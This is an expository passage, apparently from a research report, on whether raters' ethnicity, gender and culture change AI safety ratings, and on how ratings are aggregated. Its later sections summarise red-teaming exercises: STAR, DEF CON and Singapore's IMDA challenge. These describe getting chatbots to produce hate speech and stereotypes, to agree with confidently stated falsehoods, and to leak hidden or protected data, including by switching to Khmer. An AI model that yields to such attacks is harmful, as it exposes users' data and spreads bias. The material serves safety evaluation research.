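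The result for Indigenous raters rests on ten people, in a category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans. The researchers put the probability that the effect is large at only 23%. They also found that having no more than a high-school education made Indigenous raters "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Indigenous raters could therefore have been anywhere from slightly less likely than White raters to almost 16 times as likely to do so.

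### Inconsistent raters and unclear rules

Some disagreement between raters has little to do with their values. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) examined the first two phases of DICES, in which raters judged the same 990 conversations four months apart. Of the 19 people who took part in both phases, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

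Inconsistency of this kind makes real differences between groups harder to find if it affects every group equally, and it can also create false differences if it is more common in one group. Aroyo and colleagues found that American raters agreed with one another much more than Indian raters did. Indian raters may have held more varied views, or some may have found the task less clear.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied why raters disagreed, using 350 of the DICES conversations. For each rater, they had a computer learn a short set of rules that reproduced the rater's verdicts, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They compared these with rules learned from safety experts' verdicts.

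Some raters misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the safety policy was unclear about whether that was acceptable.

The lynching conversation could have caused this confusion because it was the user who mentioned lynching. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's cheerful reply, but some may have objected to the user's suggestion instead. The figures of 36% and 70% don't show how many raters objected to each.

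Oesterling and colleagues used ratings from 123 people, while Homan and colleagues used ratings from 104 people for the same conversations. The larger set presumably includes people whom Homan and colleagues removed as unreliable, so mistakes may be less common in the smaller set. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some replies that the majority of all raters accepted. They do not claim that demographic identity caused these differences.

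### DIVE, a more balanced experiment

DICES had 48 White raters and 10 Indigenous ones. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) avoided such small groups by recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of 30 intersectional groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. These groups combine two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. The resulting dataset, DIVE, includes the 637 raters who remained after quality checks.

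The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image an AI system made from it. Each rater saw about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters gave one score from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found the image, and another for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Ethnic group | Average harm to oneself | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
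| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues expressed the size of these differences as a probability. They compared scores by Black and White raters, matched for gender, age and the topic of the image. If the two groups scored images in the same way, the probability that the Black rater's score was higher would be 0.5. For harm to oneself, it was 0.57.

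Ties count as half. If 40 out of 100 such comparisons were ties, a figure of 0.57 would mean that the Black rater scored higher in 37 and the White rater in 23. The difference is real but modest. Knowing the ethnicity of two raters would help someone guess which was more bothered by an image, but the guess would often be wrong.

The probability fell to 0.53 when the question was about harm to others. White raters evidently realised that some images would bother other people more than themselves. A company could therefore reduce the difference between its Black and White raters just by changing the question, but not eliminate it.

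Women scored personal harm higher than men with a probability of 0.55, so the largest ethnic difference was only slightly bigger than the gender difference. The probability for the youngest raters compared with the oldest was 0.503, which is almost no difference.

### Agreement within and between groups

An average can hide disagreement, so researchers also measure inter-rater reliability, which is how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

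reliability = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

DIVE's overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Its raters therefore disagreed 76% as much as people scoring at random would.

The group association index uses reliability to test whether a group has a distinct point of view:

index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

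An index of 1 means that members of the group agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders. Black raters had an index of 1.12. No other ethnic group's index was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The index was higher among younger Black raters, at 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43 and 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27.

The index of 1.39 is young Black raters' agreement with one another (0.326) divided by their agreement with other people (0.235). Although they agreed more among themselves, they still disagreed with one another a great deal. The index also doesn't measure which group is stricter, since the members of a group could all agree that everything is harmless.

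To test whether these differences would change any verdicts, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters typically flagged 24 to 28 images as unsafe for bias when the other panels accepted them, about 5 or 6% of the 450 pairs chosen to test for bias. White panels typically missed 17 images in this category that the other panels flagged. A company that recruited five White raters would thus reach the same verdict as a more diverse panel on most images, but would miss some that other people find objectionable.

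In an earlier report on the same project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) looked at why raters objected. They used a language model to summarise comments from Black, East Asian and White women, and found broadly similar concerns, including stereotypes, sexual content and violence. This is weak evidence because raters commented on only 8.4% of their ratings, but it suggests that the groups often recognised the same problems and differed over how serious those problems were.

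The 2024 report also compared the diverse raters with professionals trained in a safety policy. A majority of the professionals had accepted about a quarter of the images that the diverse raters considered unsafe, which the report also describes as 25% of the images. The two groups disagreed most about bias. Nobody recorded the professionals' demographic characteristics, so the comparison doesn't show whether the raters' diversity explains the disagreement. The professionals may have accepted these images because of their training, in which case a group of untrained White raters might have objected too.

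### Studies that found little

Other researchers have found small effects or none. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed two collections of English-language comments, one rated for hate speech by 1,385 people and the other for offensiveness by 262. They found no clear effect of race or any other single rater characteristic in either collection. The wording of the comments affected the ratings much more.

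An earlier analysis of the offensiveness ratings found differences between groups, but its model had no term for each rater's own strictness. Since each person rated about 50 comments, a few harsh raters could have made a whole group look harsh. The DICES analysis included such a term, so this criticism does not apply to it.

Maurer and colleagues may have missed some real effects because their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero. They also found that some characteristics mattered in combination. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. These patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a finding about toxic comments may not apply to chatbots.

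*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It uses multilevel models to reanalyse eight datasets, including DIVE and the first two phases of DICES. Adding raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the models for six datasets. But on average these characteristics together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how strict raters were (7% for DICES and 9% for DIVE). Ethnicity alone would account for less.

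This makes it hard to argue that ethnicity is the main reason raters disagree. However, the 5% refers to strictness across all the material. A group that reacted strongly to material about lynching but was no stricter about anything else would barely affect it. Someone choosing raters for a test of racial bias should give more weight to results for that kind of material than to the average.

### Differences between countries

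Ethnic groups within one country may share many assumptions, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked at where raters came from. They found only eight suitable datasets among 1,062 candidates, because few researchers report both raters' countries and their demographics. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, family and politics.

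Adding raters' cultural zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for demographics. It did not help with DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United States or Britain. The largest effect, an 18% reduction in the unexplained variation between raters, came from a study in which raters from each culture rated a different set of images, so some of that effect may come from differences between the images rather than between the raters.

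Saakyan and colleagues then divided the world into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that probably only one group would consider unsafe. One example was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from more secular countries objected to it, but all five from more traditional countries with a similar emphasis on self-expression did.

About 10% of the items in most of the datasets were of this kind, though a stricter threshold lowers that to about 3%. An item could qualify if all three raters from one cultural group called it unsafe and only one of three from another did, which could easily happen by chance.

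Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, and having a language model imitate them would be cheaper, but so far this has worked badly. On the dataset with raters from all four cultural groups, the models that Saakyan and colleagues tested did not consistently beat a program that always answers "unsafe". The models were small, and stronger ones might do better.

Two other projects show how the choice of question limits what researchers can learn. *PluriHarms* (2026) presents evidence that judgements of harm depend on both the prompt and the person, but all its raters were based in the United States, and they judged users' prompts, not AI replies. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes an international benchmark whose raters judge replies by the laws and social norms of their own country. For Singapore, it had nine Malay-speaking and six Tamil-speaking raters. They may well notice problems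 that an American would miss, but fifteen people are too few to establish how Malay and Tamil speakers differ.

### Who rated what

The raters in these experiments were mostly paid contractors or crowd workers. DIVE's raters had to speak fluent English, have at least some technical or community college education, and agree in advance to see harmful content. Requiring consent was ethically sensible, but it excluded the people most likely to find the images upsetting. If such people are more common in one ethnic group than another, DIVE's results are misleading about how the groups differ.

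The categories are also crude. DIVE's "East Asian" group included Middle Eastern raters, and its "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians. In DICES, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "Other" group of seven to protect their privacy. So an Egyptian and a Korean could be in the same group in DIVE but in different groups in DICES.

The material was also unusual because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided earlier raters. Pairs unanimously rated unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but less than 6% of DIVE. Choosing difficult cases is a good way to study disagreement, but it lowers reliability and probably makes the differences between groups look larger than they would be in ordinary use.

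The experiments used outputs from older AI systems. The DICES conversations came from a Google chatbot that predates ChatGPT, and the DIVE images came from early systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. A current model is less likely to respond approvingly to a plan to visit a lynching tree. Its failures may be subtler, and it is unclear from these experiments whether ethnic groups would disagree more or less about them.

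A difference in ratings does not show which group is right. When Black raters score an image as more harmful than White raters do, they may have noticed a stereotype that the White raters missed, or both groups may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it matters. More diverse raters would correct an error in the first case, but in the second, someone would still have to decide whose standard to use.

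There is little evidence of either kind about the most severe risks. DIVE's raters judged sexual, violent and biased images, and the DICES questions were mostly about offensive, biased or misleading replies. People from different groups might disagree about how readily a model should refuse to write code that could be used in a cyberattack, but we can't infer much about that disagreement from experiments on insulting comments and stereotyped images.

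## What demographic categories miss, and how divided ratings become one verdict

Even if a company knows that Black raters are stricter, on average, than White raters about a certain kind of image, it doesn't know how strict a particular Black rater will be. Statisticians call the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups the "ecological fallacy." The sociologist W. S. Robinson made it famous in 1950 with US census data. Immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the United States, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where native-born residents were more literate.

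### Predicting individual raters

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic information helps a computer predict how individuals will rate online comments for toxicity. They used about 112,000 ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate component for each person, which learned that person's rating habits from examples. They then added components for demographic groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a check, they shuffled people between the groups at random.

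The model did no better with the real groups than with randomly shuffled ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its score for women was 62.23 without any group components, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve results either.

This doesn't show that all groups rate alike. The model already had examples of each person's ratings, and if you know that a rater objects to swearing, knowing that she is a woman may tell you little more. The experiment also left out race, and the comments covered all sorts of topics rather than focusing on the groups in question.

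In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to predict ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, one of which used safety ratings from DICES. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference.

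The demographic details helped mainly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique. If a dataset has only one Pacific Islander man in his late forties who left education after high school, that description identifies him, and the model can use it to recall how he rates. The details did not consistently help with raters who had common combinations.

The result is less convincing for safety than for some of the other tasks. Before testing the model on new safety raters, Orlikowski and colleagues had trained it on ratings from only 86 people, too few to reveal a modest difference between ethnic groups. For the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, they had trained it on ratings from 1,036 people.

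### Small shares and large effects

Two groups can have a real difference in their averages even when people within each group vary widely. Suppose strictness follows a bell curve in both groups and the averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between Black and White raters in DIVE. About 40% of the more lenient group would still be stricter than the average member of the stricter group. If the groups were equally large, group membership would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in strictness between people.

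The gap matters more at the extremes. If 2.3% of the lenient group found an image upsetting enough to complain about, 4% of the stricter group would. A difference that barely helps predict one person's rating could therefore nearly double the rate of complaints.

The share of variation that demography explains also depends on what people are rating. In *PluriHarms*, the traits of 100 raters explained 2.3% of the variation in how harmful they found 150 prompts, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Race had no significant effect by itself. The content of the prompts explained 27%, but the researchers had chosen prompts that ranged from benign to plainly harmful, so content was bound to explain much of the variation.

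*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives a more striking example. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether people called them sexist. Yet for the same tweet, the odds that a Black rater would call it sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. This is what such odds would mean for three kinds of tweet:

| Chance that a White rater calls the tweet sexist | Chance that a Black rater does |
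|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

If most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly harmless, raters' ethnicity will explain little of the overall variation in ratings, but it could still reverse the verdict on a borderline tweet. A company with a limited budget should therefore spend it on borderline cases. Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest that many women of different backgrounds should rate comments containing slurs aimed at women, while uncontroversial comments may need fewer raters.

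Averages across a whole dataset can also hide differences that point in opposite directions. If women call one comment toxic and men call another toxic, the two groups may look equally strict overall. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) avoided this in *Are we chasing ghosts?* by checking each comment separately for signs that raters had split into opposing camps. They then tested whether real demographic groups explained the split better than random groups of the same size. Gender and race consistently did so in four datasets, including the two parts of DICES. But where only five or six people had rated a comment, some splits did not match any possible grouping of those raters.

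### Past ratings, values and attitudes

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) compared three ways of describing a rater to a language model: demographics, examples of the person's past ratings, and a "value profile", a short description that another model wrote from those examples. The past ratings were the most useful, and the profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal.

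Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort raters into clusters. For DICES, just two clusters captured 60% of the useful information about raters, and they differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language. With four clusters, each drew almost evenly from every demographic group.

These comparisons are a little unfair to demographics. A profile that lists "high tolerance for offensive language" mostly restates how the person has been rating. It doesn't explain the tolerance, which may come partly from experiences connected with race or gender. Similarly, Maurer and colleagues found that in a large collection of social media comments, the characteristic that best predicted a toxicity rating was whether the rater thought the comment should be removed, which is nearly the same question as how toxic it is.

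A less circular finding of theirs is that raters who cared more about protecting vulnerable people from harm rated comments differently from other raters, whatever their demographic group. Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters, who came from several countries, at random into two halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the patterns they found appeared in both. A company that fills the same demographic quotas twice could therefore get two panels that rate comments quite differently.

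A company that wants a range of views could give applicants a short trial and hire both strict and lenient raters. It would still need demographic information to check that it had not left out a group, which is why Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting it. A trial made up of general insults might also fail to identify people who would recognise a coded reference to lynching.

### One pool of raters, three verdicts

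A company needs an aggregation rule to turn its raters' judgements into one verdict, however it recruits them. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters judging a chatbot's answer, 30% of one group of 850 call the answer unsafe, compared with 70% of the other 150 raters.

| Rule | Result | Verdict | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has one vote | 36% say unsafe | Safe | Individuals have equal claims, so the larger group should usually prevail |
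| Each group has equal weight | 50% say unsafe | A tie | Groups have equal claims, however many members they have |
| Any group's majority is enough | 70% of the smaller group say unsafe | Unsafe | Missing a harm to one group is worse than blocking an answer that others accept |

Under the first rule, recruiting more people in the same proportions does not help the smaller group, because a larger panel reaches the larger group's verdict more reliably. A random panel of five would call the answer unsafe about 25% of the time, but a panel of 101 only about 0.2% of the time.

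The result of equal weighting depends on the boundaries between groups, even when the ratings stay the same. If the company divides the larger group into two groups that each object at a rate of 30%, the weighted figure falls from 50% to 43% and the answer is safe. If it divides the smaller group instead, the figure rises to 57% and the answer is unsafe. The crude ethnic categories in rating experiments therefore matter, since counting Middle Eastern raters as East Asian could change a verdict.

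The third rule becomes oversensitive as the number of groups grows. Suppose there are 30 groups, as in DIVE, and only 30% of people in each group would object to an answer. With five raters from each group, the chance that at least one group produces a majority against the answer is 99.5%. With 25 raters from each, the chance is still about 41%. Giving every group a veto therefore requires large groups of raters or a stricter test than a bare majority.

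The third rule makes sense when the smaller group has noticed an insult that the others missed. If the groups only have different standards of politeness, the rule lets the strictest group decide. In the example, describing the objection as the smaller group's view would also be misleading, because 255 of the 360 people who called the answer unsafe belong to the larger group.

Rules also differ in whether they count the strength of an objection. If three raters score an image's harm as 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 and two score it as 4, the majority finds it slightly harmful, but the average is 2.2, above the middle of the scale. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that majority votes and averages both hide disagreement, and that developers make the problem worse by discarding examples on which raters disagree. They would preserve the disagreement and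 refer unresolved cases to people who are accountable for the decision. That seems sensible for a few difficult cases, but a filter that handles millions of answers must show or block most of them without human review.

### Choosing the jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a system that makes the choice of raters explicit. It learns from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The operator of a website specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example by reserving six seats for women and three for Black raters. For each new comment, the system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, and averages the predicted ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The operator can also see how often juries with the same composition would have disagreed.

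The mix of raters can change with the subject. A news site might reserve four seats for women when an article is about women's issues, and give those seats to LGBTQ raters when an article is about gay rights. This is more flexible than giving a group the same weight in every decision, and it fits the evidence that differences between demographic groups' ratings depend on the material.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to choose juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors in the original pool, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

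This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The jurors also don't take part in the new decisions, since the system only predicts what they would say. The system has little data on small groups. In the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues drew from the same pool for their 2023 study, only 23 of the 5,002 raters were non-binary, so seats for non-binary jurors would repeatedly go to simulations of the same few people.

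Most of the power stays with the operator, who chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. An operator could use this to spot fragile decisions or, less scrupulously, to find a jury that approves whatever the site wants to publish.

### Sampling people and accommodating differences

Researchers can also study the choice of participants separately from the choice of rule. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes feedback on language models from 1,500 English speakers in various countries, including samples that mirror the populations of Britain and the United States. Because the dataset links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, researchers can work out which model one group would choose and check how well that choice would suit everyone else.

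A representative sample protects well against asking only the people who are easiest to recruit, but it doesn't settle how to combine their answers. Even if the pool of 1,000 in the invented example mirrored a country's population perfectly, the smaller group would still lose a majority vote.

Work on "pluralistic alignment" tries to avoid reducing people's different views to one verdict. A model might present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. These approaches suit questions about politics or religion better than they suit safety decisions. A filter that matched the distribution of opinion in the invented example would block the same answer 36% of the time, apparently at random.

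Each user could also have a different filter. *PluriHarms* found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of what they would consider harmful. Personal filters could work well for swearing or frightening images, where the user is the person at risk. They would not work when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, because the victims have not agreed to the user's settings.

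### Whether inclusion makes a model safer

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of combining people's ratings affect the models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on the ratings and measured how much the models' toxicity scores fell.

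| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the average | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer, with no need for a trade-off between inclusion and safety. The comparison supports this only in part. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, and a model trained on so little may do badly for that reason alone. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The results therefore support taking account of how strongly people object, but they don't show that a more diverse group of raters would have produced a safer model.

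The experiments that varied the raters had mixed results. Models trained on women's ratings scored slightly lower for toxicity, by 0.035, than models trained on men's. Models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' ratings. Black raters had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings presumably changed the models less. Agreement within each group was modest, with reliability between 0.33 and 0.44.

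Adding a group's training data can therefore make a model look less safe if that group is more lenient than the evaluator. The evaluator here was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It applied the same standard whichever group had supplied the training data, so the study could not detect whether a model had become safer by that group's own standard.

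The trade-off between values was clearer than any trade-off between people. Models trained only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243, while those also trained to be emotionally aware improved by 0.159. A developer that asks its raters to consider more kinds of harm may make less progress on each.

### Language models in place of raters

Instead of recruiting a 40-year-old Latina with a college degree, a company could tell a language model to answer as one. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this in 2025, without training the model on the task. Adding demographic details to the instructions for Llama 3 8B mostly left its predictions unchanged or made them slightly worse, although it helped with judging politeness. With a larger version of Llama, the details slightly improved predictions for three tasks and worsened them for the other two, safety and offensiveness.

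One reason may be that models' answers make a group look more uniform than it is. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that chat models given a demographic identity tend to put most of the probability on a single answer. In the invented example, a model that always gave each group's most common answer would turn the smaller group's 70% into 100% and the larger group's 30% into zero. The pooled figure would drop from 36% to 15%, and the 255 objectors in the larger group would not be counted.

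Critics of descriptive representation worry that it treats everyone in a group as interchangeable. Simulating a group comes much closer to doing this than convening a panel with several real members. Using many different models may not restore the variety lost in simulation. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the preferences of 21 language models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

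Developers can also train a separate model on text from each community and combine the models according to each community's share of the population, for instance by weighting a Democratic model and a Republican one. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and difficult to test. If a model misrepresents its community's opinions, the combined result could be wrong even with correct weights.

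Models predict ratings better when they learn from individual raters. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, models given each rater's identity came closer to the real spread of opinion on divisive texts. Sorensen and colleagues used value profiles to simulate groups of 100 raters and predict which items real raters would disagree about. The predictions were better than chance but explained less than a fifth of the variation, partly because so few real people had rated each item. Both methods need ratings from real people, so they can get more use out of a panel's ratings but can't replace the panel.

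Current models may do considerably better. To find out, a company would have to compare their ratings with new ones from real members of each group, and repeat the comparison when its products started to fail in new ways. An imitation that was accurate for insults in 2024 could be wrong about a kind of image that appeared later.

Even a perfect imitation of people's ratings would leave out most of what participants can do. The volunteers who sorted complaints against the Chicago police noticed a pattern in missing-person cases that nobody had asked them about. A model trained to reproduce their categories would have supplied only the categories. Real raters can also complain that a rule is wrong, refuse to continue, or tell a journalist what they saw, so a company that saves on wages by replacing them with a simulation also loses some of the people most likely to object.

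## Who does the red teaming, and whether it changes what is found

Diversity could matter more in red teaming than in rating, because a rater who disagrees with everyone else is usually outvoted, while a red teamer only has to find one flaw that everyone else missed. Suppose a chatbot repeats an insult known mainly in one region, and each person from that region has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 0.1% for anyone else. A team of 100 outsiders would have about a 10% chance of finding it, while a team of five people from the region would have a 67% chance.

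These numbers are invented, and the argument holds only if people from the region are better than outsiders at finding the flaw. Google DeepMind tested a version of this assumption in January 2024.

### Attackers and raters from the targeted group

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red teamers tried to make a chatbot break its safety policy. They produced 8,360 dialogues, which 286 people rated. Many of the 313 participants did both jobs. All of the participants lived in the United States, and all the attacks were in English.

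A computer generated the instructions for each attack by filling in a template with random values. A red teamer might get instructions to break the rule against hate speech, be highly adversarial, act like someone looking for information, and target Black women. The red teamer then chose a topic.

Weidinger and colleagues used demographic matching, which means giving material about a group to members of that group, for both attacks and ratings. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. Group members also did most of the rating, but outsiders rated some dialogues for comparison. The p-value below is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference.

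| | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that found hate speech | 50% | 41% | Under 0.01 |
| Ratings that found discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Ratings that found a violation, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attacks that broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The paper's text gives the outsiders' figure for the two rules together as 30%, but its table gives 39%. The table is more believable, because outsiders found violations in 41% of cases for each rule separately. Even 39% is slightly odd, since a combined rate shouldn't be lower than both of its parts.

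Members of the targeted group were stricter about hate speech, but there is little sign that they were stricter about stereotypes. They more often noticed indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Only 17% of these dialogues went to both kinds of rater, so the percentages mostly compare judgements of different dialogues.

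The attacks don't provide good evidence that members of the group have an advantage over outsiders, though a useful one is possible. The p-values imply a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for breaking any rule, so members could be anywhere from 1 point worse than outsiders to 13 points better.

The design may also have removed much of the advantage of an attacker's background. The instructions told every attacker which rule to break and whom to target, and outsiders know plenty of common stereotypes. Background might help more with thinking of harms that nobody has listed.

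The choice of targets did reveal that the chatbot treated some combinations of race and gender worse than others, even though it was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. For example, it was more likely to stereotype some groups of women of colour than to stereotype white men. A test that covered race and gender separately could have missed this, no matter who carried it out.

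### Asking a third person

Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations and gave a verdict. Weidinger and colleagues call this arbitration.

Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side. In one dialogue about racism by white women, the chatbot told the user that not all white women are racist. One rater said the chatbot shouldn't call anyone racist because of their race or gender. The arbitrator agreed with the principle but decided that the chatbot was countering the user's stereotype.

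A company can use the explanations to tell whether its raters disagree about values or about the wording of a rule. Several raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, which the safety policy writers could clarify.

The evidence for arbitration comes from reading these explanations. Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether arbitrators reach better verdicts than a third rater who hasn't seen the arguments. Some direct disagreements also never reach an arbitrator, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, too close to meet the threshold.

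### The DEF CON event

Red teamers' instructions can affect what they find more than their backgrounds do. Weidinger and colleagues sorted dialogues from several projects by topic. Bias involving women was the main topic of 25% of the STAR dialogues, but of only 1% of those from a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Neither set of dialogues closely resembled everyday use. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, but about 1% of the STAR dialogues and a smaller share of those from DEF CON. The gap is large, although users may have flagged many of those answers for being unhelpful rather than harmful.

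At the DEF CON event in August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Some participants came from outside the hacking community. Mislove's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) mentions people from community organisations and 16 community colleges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, say one organiser flew in 220 students from 18 states.

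Participants could choose from 21 tasks, and points counted towards a prize. They tried to extract a hidden credit card number in 2,350 conversations, but tried to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another in only 773. They tested whether a model answered similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently in just 191. Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give the figure as 45.39%.

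OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' finding that the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. A person who spoke confidently about a subject could get a model to agree with something false, so an innocent user might do the same by accident. A filter that looks for malicious users would miss this problem.

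Mislove, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the companies would receive the data to improve their models. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because the dataset did not identify the company behind each conversation, and some companies had supplied models with little safety training while others had added extra protections. The slides also give conversation counts by task, not by participants' background, so they cannot show whether the students found anything the hackers missed.

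### Asking participants what to look for

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an exercise in late 2024 with 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and another 308 people online. IMDA gave the specialists a say before testing began, when they discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries.

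The evaluation started with nine categories of bias that drew on an American benchmark. The Indian participants added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. This is better evidence than STAR provides that participants' backgrounds can change what an evaluation looks for, although an American team could also have learned about caste by reading about India.

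The participants tested four models while acting as ordinary users. In one Hindi conversation, a user said that a man named Samar was very dirty and asked for six possible occupations. The model's suggestions included cleaning sewers and disposing of dead animals. The answer may seem just literal to someone who doesn't know that Indian society has long forced such work on the lowest castes.

Human judges accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that participants flagged in person, and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged online. About 69% of the accepted in-person examples were in regional languages. IMDA did not divide the failures by the number of attempts, and the participants were not equally fluent in English, so this figure does not show that the models failed more often in regional languages. Similarly, 86% of the examples needed only one prompt, but the scoring favored such examples, giving three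 points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three.

Some of the participants' judgements were open to dispute despite their local knowledge. Participants flagged a list of Indian visionaries because all the names sounded Hindu, but the list included B. R. Ambedkar, who left Hinduism for Buddhism. Other prompts forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes, and IMDA acknowledges that the models may have picked whichever group came first.

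IMDA advised developers to use more representative data and to tell users how well a model supports each language. It planned to build benchmarks and automate more of the testing. These measures could help with future models, but they do not fix the four models in the exercise.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives early results from a second exercise, in which over 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps. One participant needed over an hour to succeed in English, but succeeded immediately with the same app in Khmer. This is only one person's experience, and if they tried English first, that practice could have helped them in Khmer. Because the apps were simulated, there was no product to fix.

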